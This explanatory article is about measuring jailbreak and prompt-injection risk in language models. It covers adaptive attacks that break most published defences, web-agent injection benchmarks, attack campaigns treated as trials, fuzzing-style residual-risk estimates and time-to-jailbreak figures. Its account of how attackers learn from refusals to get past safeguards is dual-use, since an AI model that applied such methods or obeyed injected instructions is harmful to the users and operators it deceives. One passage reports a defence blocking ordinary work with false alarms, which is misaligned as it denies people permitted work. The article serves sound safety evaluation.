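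The researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the target output) in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

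In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence. The chance of any harmful answer is higher, because the same information can be worded in many ways. The researchers therefore also sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched the responses for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

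That version doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it needs at least ten queries that produce some harmful responses. If every sampled response is a refusal, it fails for the same reason as the Beta mixture. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. This method draws responses from a source that produces harm more often, then reweights them to correct for the difference. For most queries, its estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with direct estimates from 10,000.

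Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. If users send a kind of query that the test lacked, the line is fitted to the wrong population, and the forecast may be far too low. The ten highest scores must also be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. A rare group of much more dangerous queries could be absent from a test of 1,000 but account for most of the risk in a day of 10 million. The researchers checked extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but one day of the chatbot's traffic is over 3,000 times the size of its test.

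### A certain lower bound for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues avoid extrapolation by computing a lower bound for one fixed prompt. They use the model's internal activations to guide a search for harmful responses. As soon as the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search can stop there and count the probability of reaching that point. This assumes that nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm.

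In one experiment, a small Llama model received a prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least one in 1.7 million, so someone who sent the prompt 10 million times should expect at least about six harmful responses. Together, the bounds put the average number of attempts needed for one success anywhere from about 20 to 1.7 million. The budget allowed only about 70 sampled responses, and more sampling would have lowered the upper bound.

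Some of the lower bounds are too small to indicate how often users will see a response. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model at a temperature of 0.4, the search proved a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which only refutes a claim that the model can never produce the response.

The guarantee depends on exact output probabilities and a correct judge. In this experiment, the judge was a list of three phrases, and a response that mentioned one of them harmlessly would still have counted towards the bound. Poor search guidance is less serious because it lowers the bound without making it false. With Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2, the search found nothing and the bound was zero, which is no evidence that the prompt is safe.

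## When attackers learn from the system's answers

Attackers can often learn something from a refusal, such as which part of a request triggered it, and adaptive attackers use this to choose their next attempt. The forecasts for repeated attempts assume that attackers learn nothing from refusals. The example chatbot's suite doesn't simulate adaptive attackers either, because its developer wrote all 3,000 prompts before the chatbot had answered any of them.

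### The average input and the best attacker

Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that input *x* produces a failure. The suite draws its inputs from a distribution *D* that doesn't depend on the chatbot's answers, so it estimates the average

*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all inputs. An adaptive attacker follows a strategy, π, which is a rule for picking the next input from all the earlier inputs and answers. Let Π be the set of strategies available to attackers with a given skill, equipment and access, and let *B* be the number of attempts they can make. The developer then needs to know

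*V*(*B*) = max over π in Π of Pr(at least one failure in *B* attempts | π)

This is the best result that any attacker in the set can reach within the budget.

The formula for retries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, also stops working, because the chance of success now changes from one attempt to the next. If *h*ₜ is the chance that attempt *t* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

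1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…

with one factor for each attempt. For an attacker who merely repeats requests of mixed difficulty, *h*ₜ falls. For one who learns, it can rise.

A clean result gives an upper bound on *p*. But *p* gives only a lower bound on *V*(*B*), because anyone can draw *B* fresh inputs from *D* and succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴮ, and the best attacker does at least as well. A clean result therefore limits how high this lower bound can be, but *V*(*B*) can still be anything up to 1.

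### A lock with 20 bits

Suppose a lock opens only to one 20-digit code of zeros and ones. There are 1,048,576 possible codes, so a random guess opens it about once in a million attempts. A tester who makes 3,000 random guesses has a 99.7% chance of never opening the lock, and would then report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,002. This report would be correct, since the true rate is about a thousand times lower.

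Suppose the lock also displays how many of the 20 bits are right. An attacker can enter any code, note the count, and change one bit at a time, keeping each change that raises the count and reversing each one that lowers it. This opens the lock in about 20 attempts on average and never takes more than 21. If the lock is still closed, the attacker has a one in 2,047 chance of opening it on the eleventh attempt and a one in three chance on the twentieth, and is certain to open it on the twenty-first.

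| | Lock that shows only whether it opened | Lock that also shows the count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a random guess opens it | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Chance of passing 3,000 random trials | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 95% upper bound after passing | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 1,002 |
| Best attacker's chance within 21 attempts | 0.002% | 100% |

The two locks are equally likely to pass the test, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A clean result is therefore no evidence that the tester has the secure lock rather than the one that opens in 21 attempts.

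Adaptation helps only if the answers contain information. When the lock shows only whether it opened, every strategy needs at least 2¹⁹ + 0.5 attempts on average, or about 524,000, to find the code, according to a result cited in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021). The lock with the count is a two-colour version of the board game Mastermind, as *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) explains. For a code of *n* bits, the number of guesses the best strategies need grows only in proportion to *n*/log *n*.

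The attacker can guess at random. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, notes that random guesses are good enough in Mastermind if the player uses the counts. For the 20-bit lock, 15 random guesses and their counts leave only one possible code more than 99% of the time. The tester's first 15 trials would therefore usually have been enough to work out the code, but a tester who records only "did not open" loses the counts needed to do so.

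### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Language models fall somewhere between the two locks, and how much an attacker can learn from them has to be measured by experiment. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed collections of attacks or generic automated attacks with small budgets. For each defence, Nasr and his colleagues chose the one of their own methods they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Their attack success rate exceeded 90% on most of the 12.

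Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on the user's request when it reads material from elsewhere. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, still let 71% of adaptive attacks through.

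The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a judge's false alarms are unlikely to explain such large increases. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. One participant's success counted as a success for the whole group, which is also how *V*(*B*) works when whoever finds an attack can share it.

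These results refute the claim that the 12 defences are robust. They don't show how much effort a real attacker would need to break each one, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and tested only whether a defence could fail. The team also tested each defence separately and warns against comparing the rates between defences.

### Separating learning from extra attempts

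An adaptive attack usually makes many attempts where the fixed test made one, so repetition alone may explain part of any increase in successful attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures in *BrowseSafe++* that allow a rough check of this. They collected prompt injections from live websites and replayed them, word for word, against seven AI agents that browse the web for users. They then let an automated attacker revise each injection based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all, on the same 1,024 tasks.

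The third column below gives the highest success rate that 64 independent repeats of the original injection could achieve, which is the rate they would have if all tasks were equally hard.

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Ceiling for 64 repeats | Up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73.4% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27.0% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 78.81% |
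| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85.1% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 92.7% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85.1% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 95.41% |

The revised attacks did far better against GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 than repetition alone could have. Against Sonnet 5 they stayed below the ceiling for repetition, so by this arithmetic repetition alone could explain the result. That ceiling is much higher than repetition would likely reach, though, because real injections surely differ in difficulty.

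New wording might also help an attacker that ignores the system's answers. *Red-TTT* (2026) controls for this by giving two automated attackers the same number of attempts. One generates new attacks without changing its approach, and the other learns from the target's responses. The one that learned had a higher success rate in every configuration, and it succeeded on some hard cases where the other never did.

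Success also depended heavily on the attack's goal. Against Sonnet 5, Chen and colleagues succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where the goal was to alter the agent's answer, but only 7.90% of those where the goal was to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message. A single success rate for "adaptive attacks" can hide this gap.

### Web-agent defences in November 2026

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that use screenshots to read web pages. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took a harmful step, such as requesting a malicious file, before the defence stopped it. Adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 91.99% of the time across 11 defences for agents that get both screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and 91.87% of the time across 10 defences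 for agents that see only screenshots.

Those averages make adaptation look more important than it was. With no defence, fixed attack pages already succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time, and most of the defences hardly changed those rates. The results for four defences on the first kind of agent are more informative. The "older pages" in the table come from an earlier benchmark, in which the attacks' malicious purpose was stated openly.

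| Defence | Older fixed pages | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

All four defences had no failures in 171 runs on the older pages. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.7% if those runs were independent, and 5.1% if the three runs of each of the 57 cases always agreed. Either bound may well hold for the older pages. But for three of the defences, nearly all of the damage came from switching to different fixed pages, before any attacker had adapted. Only SnapGuard did fairly well on the new fixed pages and then collapsed when attackers could learn from its reports.

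Lucky retries don't explain SnapGuard's collapse. The attacker had at most ten rounds to choose a page. Zhang and colleagues then ran that page three more times and counted only those runs.

DeAction checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task. On the agents in the table, the attack success rate against it barely moved. This is limited evidence of robustness, because adaptation raised the rate from 60.9% to 88.3% on agents that see only screenshots. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 ordinary runs on the agents in the table, so some of its resistance came from obstructing legitimate work. The attackers had only ten rounds to adapt, which the researchers acknowledge is a small number.

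### Weak and strong adaptive attackers

A low success rate under adaptive attack could mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that 4.9% of 1,440 fixed jailbreak prompts got past its defence, but only 1.4% did after an attack adapted them. The attack targeted only one component of the defence, and the paper suggests that the changes may have made the prompts less effective as jailbreaks. The best attacker could do at least as well as the fixed prompts by sending them unchanged, so the fall from 4.9% to 1.4% shows that this attack was far from the best one.

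*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, handles a similar problem more carefully. It reports tests with an automated attacker that learns from partial successes, but in most configurations the attacker had none to learn from. The paper doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to attacks that an attacker prepares without seeing the defended model.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effect of attacker strength by using language models to attack other language models in 100 scenarios. The attackers received partial credit for getting close. In the main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models, which had 150 attempts at each scenario. Against attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself, the model resisted in 87 scenarios,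 and in 66 when the attacker had up to 320 attempts.

A developer who had only the weaker attackers would have reported a clean result over 100 scenarios, with an upper bound of 3%. That bound would have been valid for those attackers, but it would have gone out of date as soon as attackers got access to a better model, even if the model under test stayed the same.

The first 150 attempts broke 13 of the 100 scenarios, and the next 170 broke 21 of the remaining 87, a higher rate per attempt. Repetition alone would have produced a falling rate. The rise is what we would expect from an attacker who learns, but with only 34 successes in total, it could be chance.

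Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual external defences, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. The rates therefore measure how well the model alone ignores planted instructions, not how often criminals succeed against Google's products.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Critics of this research object that its attackers have access and patience that real attackers lack. In some of the tests by Nasr and his co-authors, the attacker saw a filter's confidence score after every attempt. Attackers see much less when they use a deployed service, and they can also lose access to it. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a company may warn, restrict or ban a user whose requests repeatedly trigger its filters.

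In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and concluded that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker, for example by assuming an impractical number of queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't query these systems or see their gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output.

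How far this applies to chatbots depends on the attacker's access. Most attackers can't see the gradients of a commercial chatbot, but anyone with an account can query it. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their survey mostly describes companies' own models. They found that all six attacks they studied were still relevant in practice, partly because some versions need few queries.

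The injections that Chen and his co-authors found on live websites support the objection better. Attackers had used them, but the injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when replayed. A 90% success rate in a laboratory is therefore a poor predictor of the share of today's attacks that work.

Some critics argue that developers can manage the risk without a model that resists every attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends designing the surrounding system so that attacks are less likely, and Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* discusses how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. Both positions are consistent with the results on adaptive attacks. But if a developer relies on the surrounding system, the evidence for safety has to come from tests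 of that system, not from the model passing a fixed set of prompts.

### The reply from security practice

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle they trace to Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers. Secrets leak, and when they do, any defence that depends on them fails everywhere it is used. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences for image classifiers, argues that a convincing test should at least let the attacker query the system and know its architecture and training algorithm.

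Secrecy may also protect a system less than its developer hopes. One of the 12 defences, MELON, relies on a hidden check. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it. Hiding information did help in one of Google DeepMind's experiments. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 92% of scenarios when its reasoning was visible and all of them when its reasoning was hidden. A defence gets stronger when its answers reveal less, but a developer can't infer that a better attacker would fail. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios without seeing the reasoning.

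There is also a logical reason to give attackers generous access. An attacker can ignore any extra access, so enlarging the set Π can never lower *V*(*B*). *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) recounts a dispute over this point. The developers of a defence called Sabre argued that attacks without gradients were out of scope because their threat model gave the attacker gradients. Their critic replied that such an attacker can ignore the gradients.

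A defence that holds against the best attacker with generous access also holds against everyone with less. If it fails against that attacker, it may still stop an ordinary criminal, but finding out requires a test with the access an ordinary criminal would have. Critics are right that a laboratory break doesn't show whether the defence would fail under those conditions. The developer's fixed suite doesn't show this either, because an attacker with realistic access can still learn from refusals.

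Another reason to give testers advantages is that a malicious actor might put in far more work than a red team can, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends doing so.

### What limits and bans achieve

A ban reduces *B*, and therefore *V*(*B*), by an amount that depends on what the attacker has learned before the ban. Suppose the owner of the 20-bit lock bans every account after five wrong guesses. If the lock shows only whether it opened, an attacker needs about 105,000 accounts on average. If it shows the count, five accounts are enough, because the attacker keeps what the banned accounts revealed. Bans are therefore a strong defence against attackers who only repeat themselves, but much weaker against those who learn from the lock's answers.

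Well-funded groups can get accounts in large numbers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, collecting answers to train their own models. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned.

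This shows that a limit per account doesn't stop an attacker who uses many accounts. Jailbreakers might not be able to operate on the same scale, though, because most of these requests looked harmless individually, and attempts to get forbidden answers are more likely to trigger filters. Anthropic also eventually detected the campaigns, and caught one while it was still running.

Attackers can avoid a service's limits by practising elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had worked against one agent and tried them, without further queries or changes, on agents built on two other models. Average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%. But the defences did not change between models, so this attacker would need to practise on a copy of the target's defence, or something close to it. A company that keeps its filters private denies attackers that copy, at least until the details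 leak. GovAI notes that safeguards of this kind are currently ineffective for models that people can download and run themselves, and there is no operator to ban anyone.

A developer who wants credit for bans and limits can include them in the test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of a structured safety argument, counts account suspensions among the safeguards. Its red team may send any input in any order, and has at least the access and resources that the developer expects novice attackers to have. The result then applies to *V*(*B*) for a stated group of attackers and set of limits. But novices can copy what experts publish, so the testers would also need every working attack that a novice could find online.

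## What an unsuccessful attack campaign shows

If an expert sends the chatbot 100 probes, each based on the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If none of the probes gets a harmful response, treating them as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But a different first probe could have led the expert to send a different sequence, and the developer has seen the chatbot's responses to only one.

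### Campaigns as trials

The formula for zero failures still applies if *n* is the number of independent campaigns and *p* is the chance that a new campaign of the same kind breaks the chatbot.

| Clean campaigns | 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A chatbot that breaks in 45% of attack campaigns would survive five in a row about 5% of the time. Five unsuccessful campaigns therefore put an upper bound of only about 45% on the break rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 unsuccessful campaigns, which would keep one expert busy for more than a year if each lasted a week.

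A campaign's length still matters. One clean campaign of 1,000 probes gives the same bound of 95% as one of 100, but the bound applies to a more persistent attacker. The table does not include evidence from a positive control, which can make a single campaign much more informative.

### What makes campaigns independent

Campaigns count as separate only if each starts without information from the others. If five experts compare notes every evening, the other four use what they learn from the first one's failures to decide what to try next. They may well be more dangerous together, but the developer has observed only one large campaign.

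If the 2,000 unsuccessful submissions to Anthropic's private Fable 5 competition were independent trials, the upper bound on the chance that a submission succeeds would be 0.15%. If instead 40 people had made 50 submissions each, learning as they went, the upper bound on the chance that a person succeeds would be 7.2%. That bound would be higher if the participants had shared what they learned.

A tester can easily give an automated attacker a fresh start by wiping its memory and running it again. The runs are then independent samples of what that one program can do, but they all share its skills and blind spots. A developer who wants to know about other attackers should therefore treat each attacker as a cluster, like the templates in the earlier example. Under the same beta-binomial model, six unsuccessful runs of one program are consistent with a break probability of up to 39% if the correlation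 between runs is 0, 80% if it is 0.5, and 95% if it is 1.

### Six campaigns behind 15,000 attacks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a defence that leaked nothing in 15,000 adaptive attacks. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten attacks per round and used the chatbot's answers to write the next ten. The successful defence was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt.

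The researchers tested the filter alone and with all their other defences. Each version went through three runs of 500 rounds, with 5,000 attacks per run. That makes 30,000 attacks in total, so the paper's figure of 15,000 matches the number for only one version.

| What counts as a trial | Clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each attack, using the paper's total | 15,000 | 0.02% per attack |
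| Each attack, using six runs of 5,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% per attack |
| Each campaign, both versions together | 6 | 39% per campaign |
| Each campaign, one version | 3 | 63% per campaign |

The first and last rows are consistent for a campaign of 5,000 attacks, although they look very different. If each attack independently had a 0.02% chance of success, such a campaign would succeed 63% of the time. But the 0.02% figure is misleading for an attacker who has already learned from 5,000 answers. It would imply at most a 2% chance of a leak in the next 100 attacks, which the data don't support.

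The other defences show why the length of a campaign matters. None of the five tested individually leaked all its secrets in the first 25 rounds, but all five had a critical leak in longer runs, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Deep and colleagues describe long probing followed by a sudden breakthrough. However, an attacker with a small, constant chance of success in each round would produce the same pattern. With one critical leak per defence, we can't tell from the timing alone how much the attacker learned.

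A more basic problem with the clean result is that the program that scored the attacks, like the filter, looked for exact text from the system prompt. Almost any leak it could recognise was therefore one that the filter would already have blocked. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss secrets that are reworded or encoded. The scoring program's sensitivity to such leaks is close to zero, so even a thousand clean campaigns would give no useful bound on how often they occur.

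The filter did block exact text, which is a real achievement, because the same chatbot with no defence disclosed its full system prompt by the ninth round. The combined defence is less convincing evidence for the filter. When the researchers removed the filter from it, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of those leaks contained one. If failure means leaking a secret, the combined defence also had a clean campaign without the filter. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.)

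### Estimating what a search has yet to find

Counting campaigns ignores what happened during them. Software testers have a way to use some of that information. They often test programs by fuzzing, in which a tool generates millions of inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares the tester to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and each kind of behaviour it triggers in the program is a species.

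Suppose a collector catches 20 butterflies: nine of one species, five of another, three of a third, and one each of three more. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is

number of species seen exactly once / number of individuals = 3/20 = 15%

To see why, take one of the 20 away at random and ask whether its species is missing from the other 19. The answer is yes only for the three species seen once, so the chance is 3/20. More formally, if species *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected value of the estimate after *n* catches is

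Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the chance that the *n*th catch was a new species.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads image files. A species was a path through the program's code, together with whether the input crashed the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million.

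The fuzzer found no crashes all week. The first crash would count as a new species, so its probability can't exceed the probability of finding any new species. Böhme therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate of the second probability as an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that continued testing would find a failure.

The Good-Turing figure is a loose upper bound on the crash rate. If the 63.6 million inputs had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the rate below one in 21 million, about 150 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is useful because it can distinguish between clean results from the same number of tests. Suppose two testers each send 3,000 prompts and see no failures. One sees ten kinds of behaviour, each many times, while the other sees 300 kinds only once each. The rule of three gives both testers the same bound, but the estimated chance that the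 next prompt produces a new kind of behaviour is zero for the first and 10% for the second.

Böhme adds that these estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. They don't account for crashes that need other kinds of input.

### When the fuzzer learns

AFL is an adaptive fuzzer. It saves any input that reaches new code and alters it to make more inputs. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing still worked reasonably well with it. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that these estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk in adaptive fuzzing, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach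 the acceptable risk.

For example, a fuzzer might have tried a million inputs and reached every known path at least twice. It then finds a promising input, and 100 variations of it reveal five new paths. The current discovery rate is about 5%, but the Good-Turing estimate is five in a million because it averages over all the earlier inputs. The estimate would similarly be too low for a jailbreaker who has just noticed a weakness.

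Ecologists have a related problem when they search more intensively where they have already found something. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that they correct for it with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to observations the search was more likely to include, and calls for similar corrections in software testing. It also notes that testers, unlike ecologists, can compare predictions with results while the campaign is still running.

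The most recent improvement deals with a different source of error. One input usually runs many pieces of code, and the Good-Turing estimate counts each new piece separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability of a discovery becomes 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the inputs that run at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

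In non-adaptive tests on eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. When the researchers used the estimates to decide when to stop testing, the error in the stopping time was about a seventh as large. On four programs with real bugs, both methods still greatly overestimated the chance of finding one. The average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk with the new method and 124 to 3,557 times with Good-Turing. (The paper describes this as an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but its figures for the individual programs show a factor of between 3 and 20.)

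Estimation remains much harder for adaptive fuzzing. One estimator from 2021 was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. Another from the same year was too high by a factor of about 70, which Lee and Böhme reduced to about 33. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate of this size could lead a developer to release an unsafe program.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to count than paths

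Software testers can agree on what a path is because the code defines it. This doesn't work for a language model, because practically every prompt runs the same code. A single prompt is enough for nearly complete code coverage, and the differences that matter are in the numbers the code processes.

The tester can instead classify the responses, but the estimate then depends on how finely the tester divides them, and the data don't determine which division is right. If the chatbot's 3,000 responses all count as "refusal", no class has occurred only once and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If every differently worded response is its own class, all 3,000 have occurred once and the estimate is 100%.

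*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes putting two failures in the same class if the same remedy would fix both. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorts the failures. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows an unseen kind of failure, and the bound remains valid however often the tester checks it. In the paper's experiments, the bound held more than 95% of the time. But it covers only failures that GPT-5.6 Sol would classify as new, and another judge might divide the failures differently.

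A tester who finds no failures to sort could classify the refusals instead, but a new kind of refusal isn't obviously a step towards a jailbreak. When a fuzzer reaches a new code path, it is at least testing behaviour that it hadn't tested before.

Good-Turing methods work better where developers can list the conditions a system will meet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies them to machine-learning systems that process sensor data, and estimates how much of their use falls into conditions with too few examples. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to list conditions covering everything people might ask.

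### Hours without a break

Time is easier to agree on. If an attacker breaks a system at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no break in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. At a constant rate, the roughly 1,000 hours of Anthropic's public competition on an older model rule out more than one universal jailbreak per 334 hours of similar effort.

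The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate, which treats 100 people working for one hour each as equivalent to one person working for 100 hours. If attackers learn, the rate rises during each person's campaign. Suppose it rises in proportion to time spent, reaching *ct* after *t* hours. The chance that one person has no success in *T* hours is then e^(−*cT*²/2). The table shows what 100 hours without a successful attack would rule out under each assumption.

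| Break rate | Who spent the 100 clean hours | Bound for a one-hour attacker | Bound for a 100-hour attacker |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Constant | Either | 3.0% | 95% |
| Rising with time | 100 people, one hour each | 3.0% | over 99.99% |
| Rising with time | One person | 0.03% | 95% |

If an attacker's rate of success rises with time spent, a hundred short failed attempts do not rule out that a patient expert is almost certain to succeed. A single long failed campaign also leaves a high upper bound on the expert's chance of success, but it is good evidence that casual attackers are unlikely to succeed. A developer who reports total hours should therefore also report how many people took part and how long each one worked.

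When some attacks succeed, testers can measure how the success rate changes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) calculates the chance that an attacker's next strategy breaks an AI agent after all the earlier ones have failed. Its statistical model lets this chance rise or fall freely for each harmful goal, and estimates how much the language of the attack multiplies it. Testers cannot fit this model if no attack succeeds.

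### The 40-fold increase in time to a jailbreak

The best-known figures for how long it takes to break a system's safeguards come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert red-teamers needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested by then.

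Both findings can be true because safeguards can make a jailbreak much harder to find without removing it. The report credits extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Part of the gap also arises because the first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, so its recorded time left out the work of finding that weakness, while the second required a new attack.

Each system's time is also a single observation. If breaks arrive at a constant rate and the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in one comparison out of 41. With the same constant-rate assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because the time skilled work takes usually varies less than a constant rate implies. Even so, two timings can't establish that safeguards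 in general became 40 times stronger.

AISI says that progress has been uneven. It found jailbreaks much faster outside biology and in models that anyone can download. AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in AISI's data.

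### The budget behind "held"

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models in July 2026. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking.

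| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that the last two models "held against every attack we ran", but that this is "not a certificate of safety". Each model faced 1,500 attacks, each tried first on 40 requests, for a total of 60,000 attacked requests per model. One experienced red-teamer designed the 500 expert-guided attacks. All 1,500 were static. The researchers left out methods that adapt to the target, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much.

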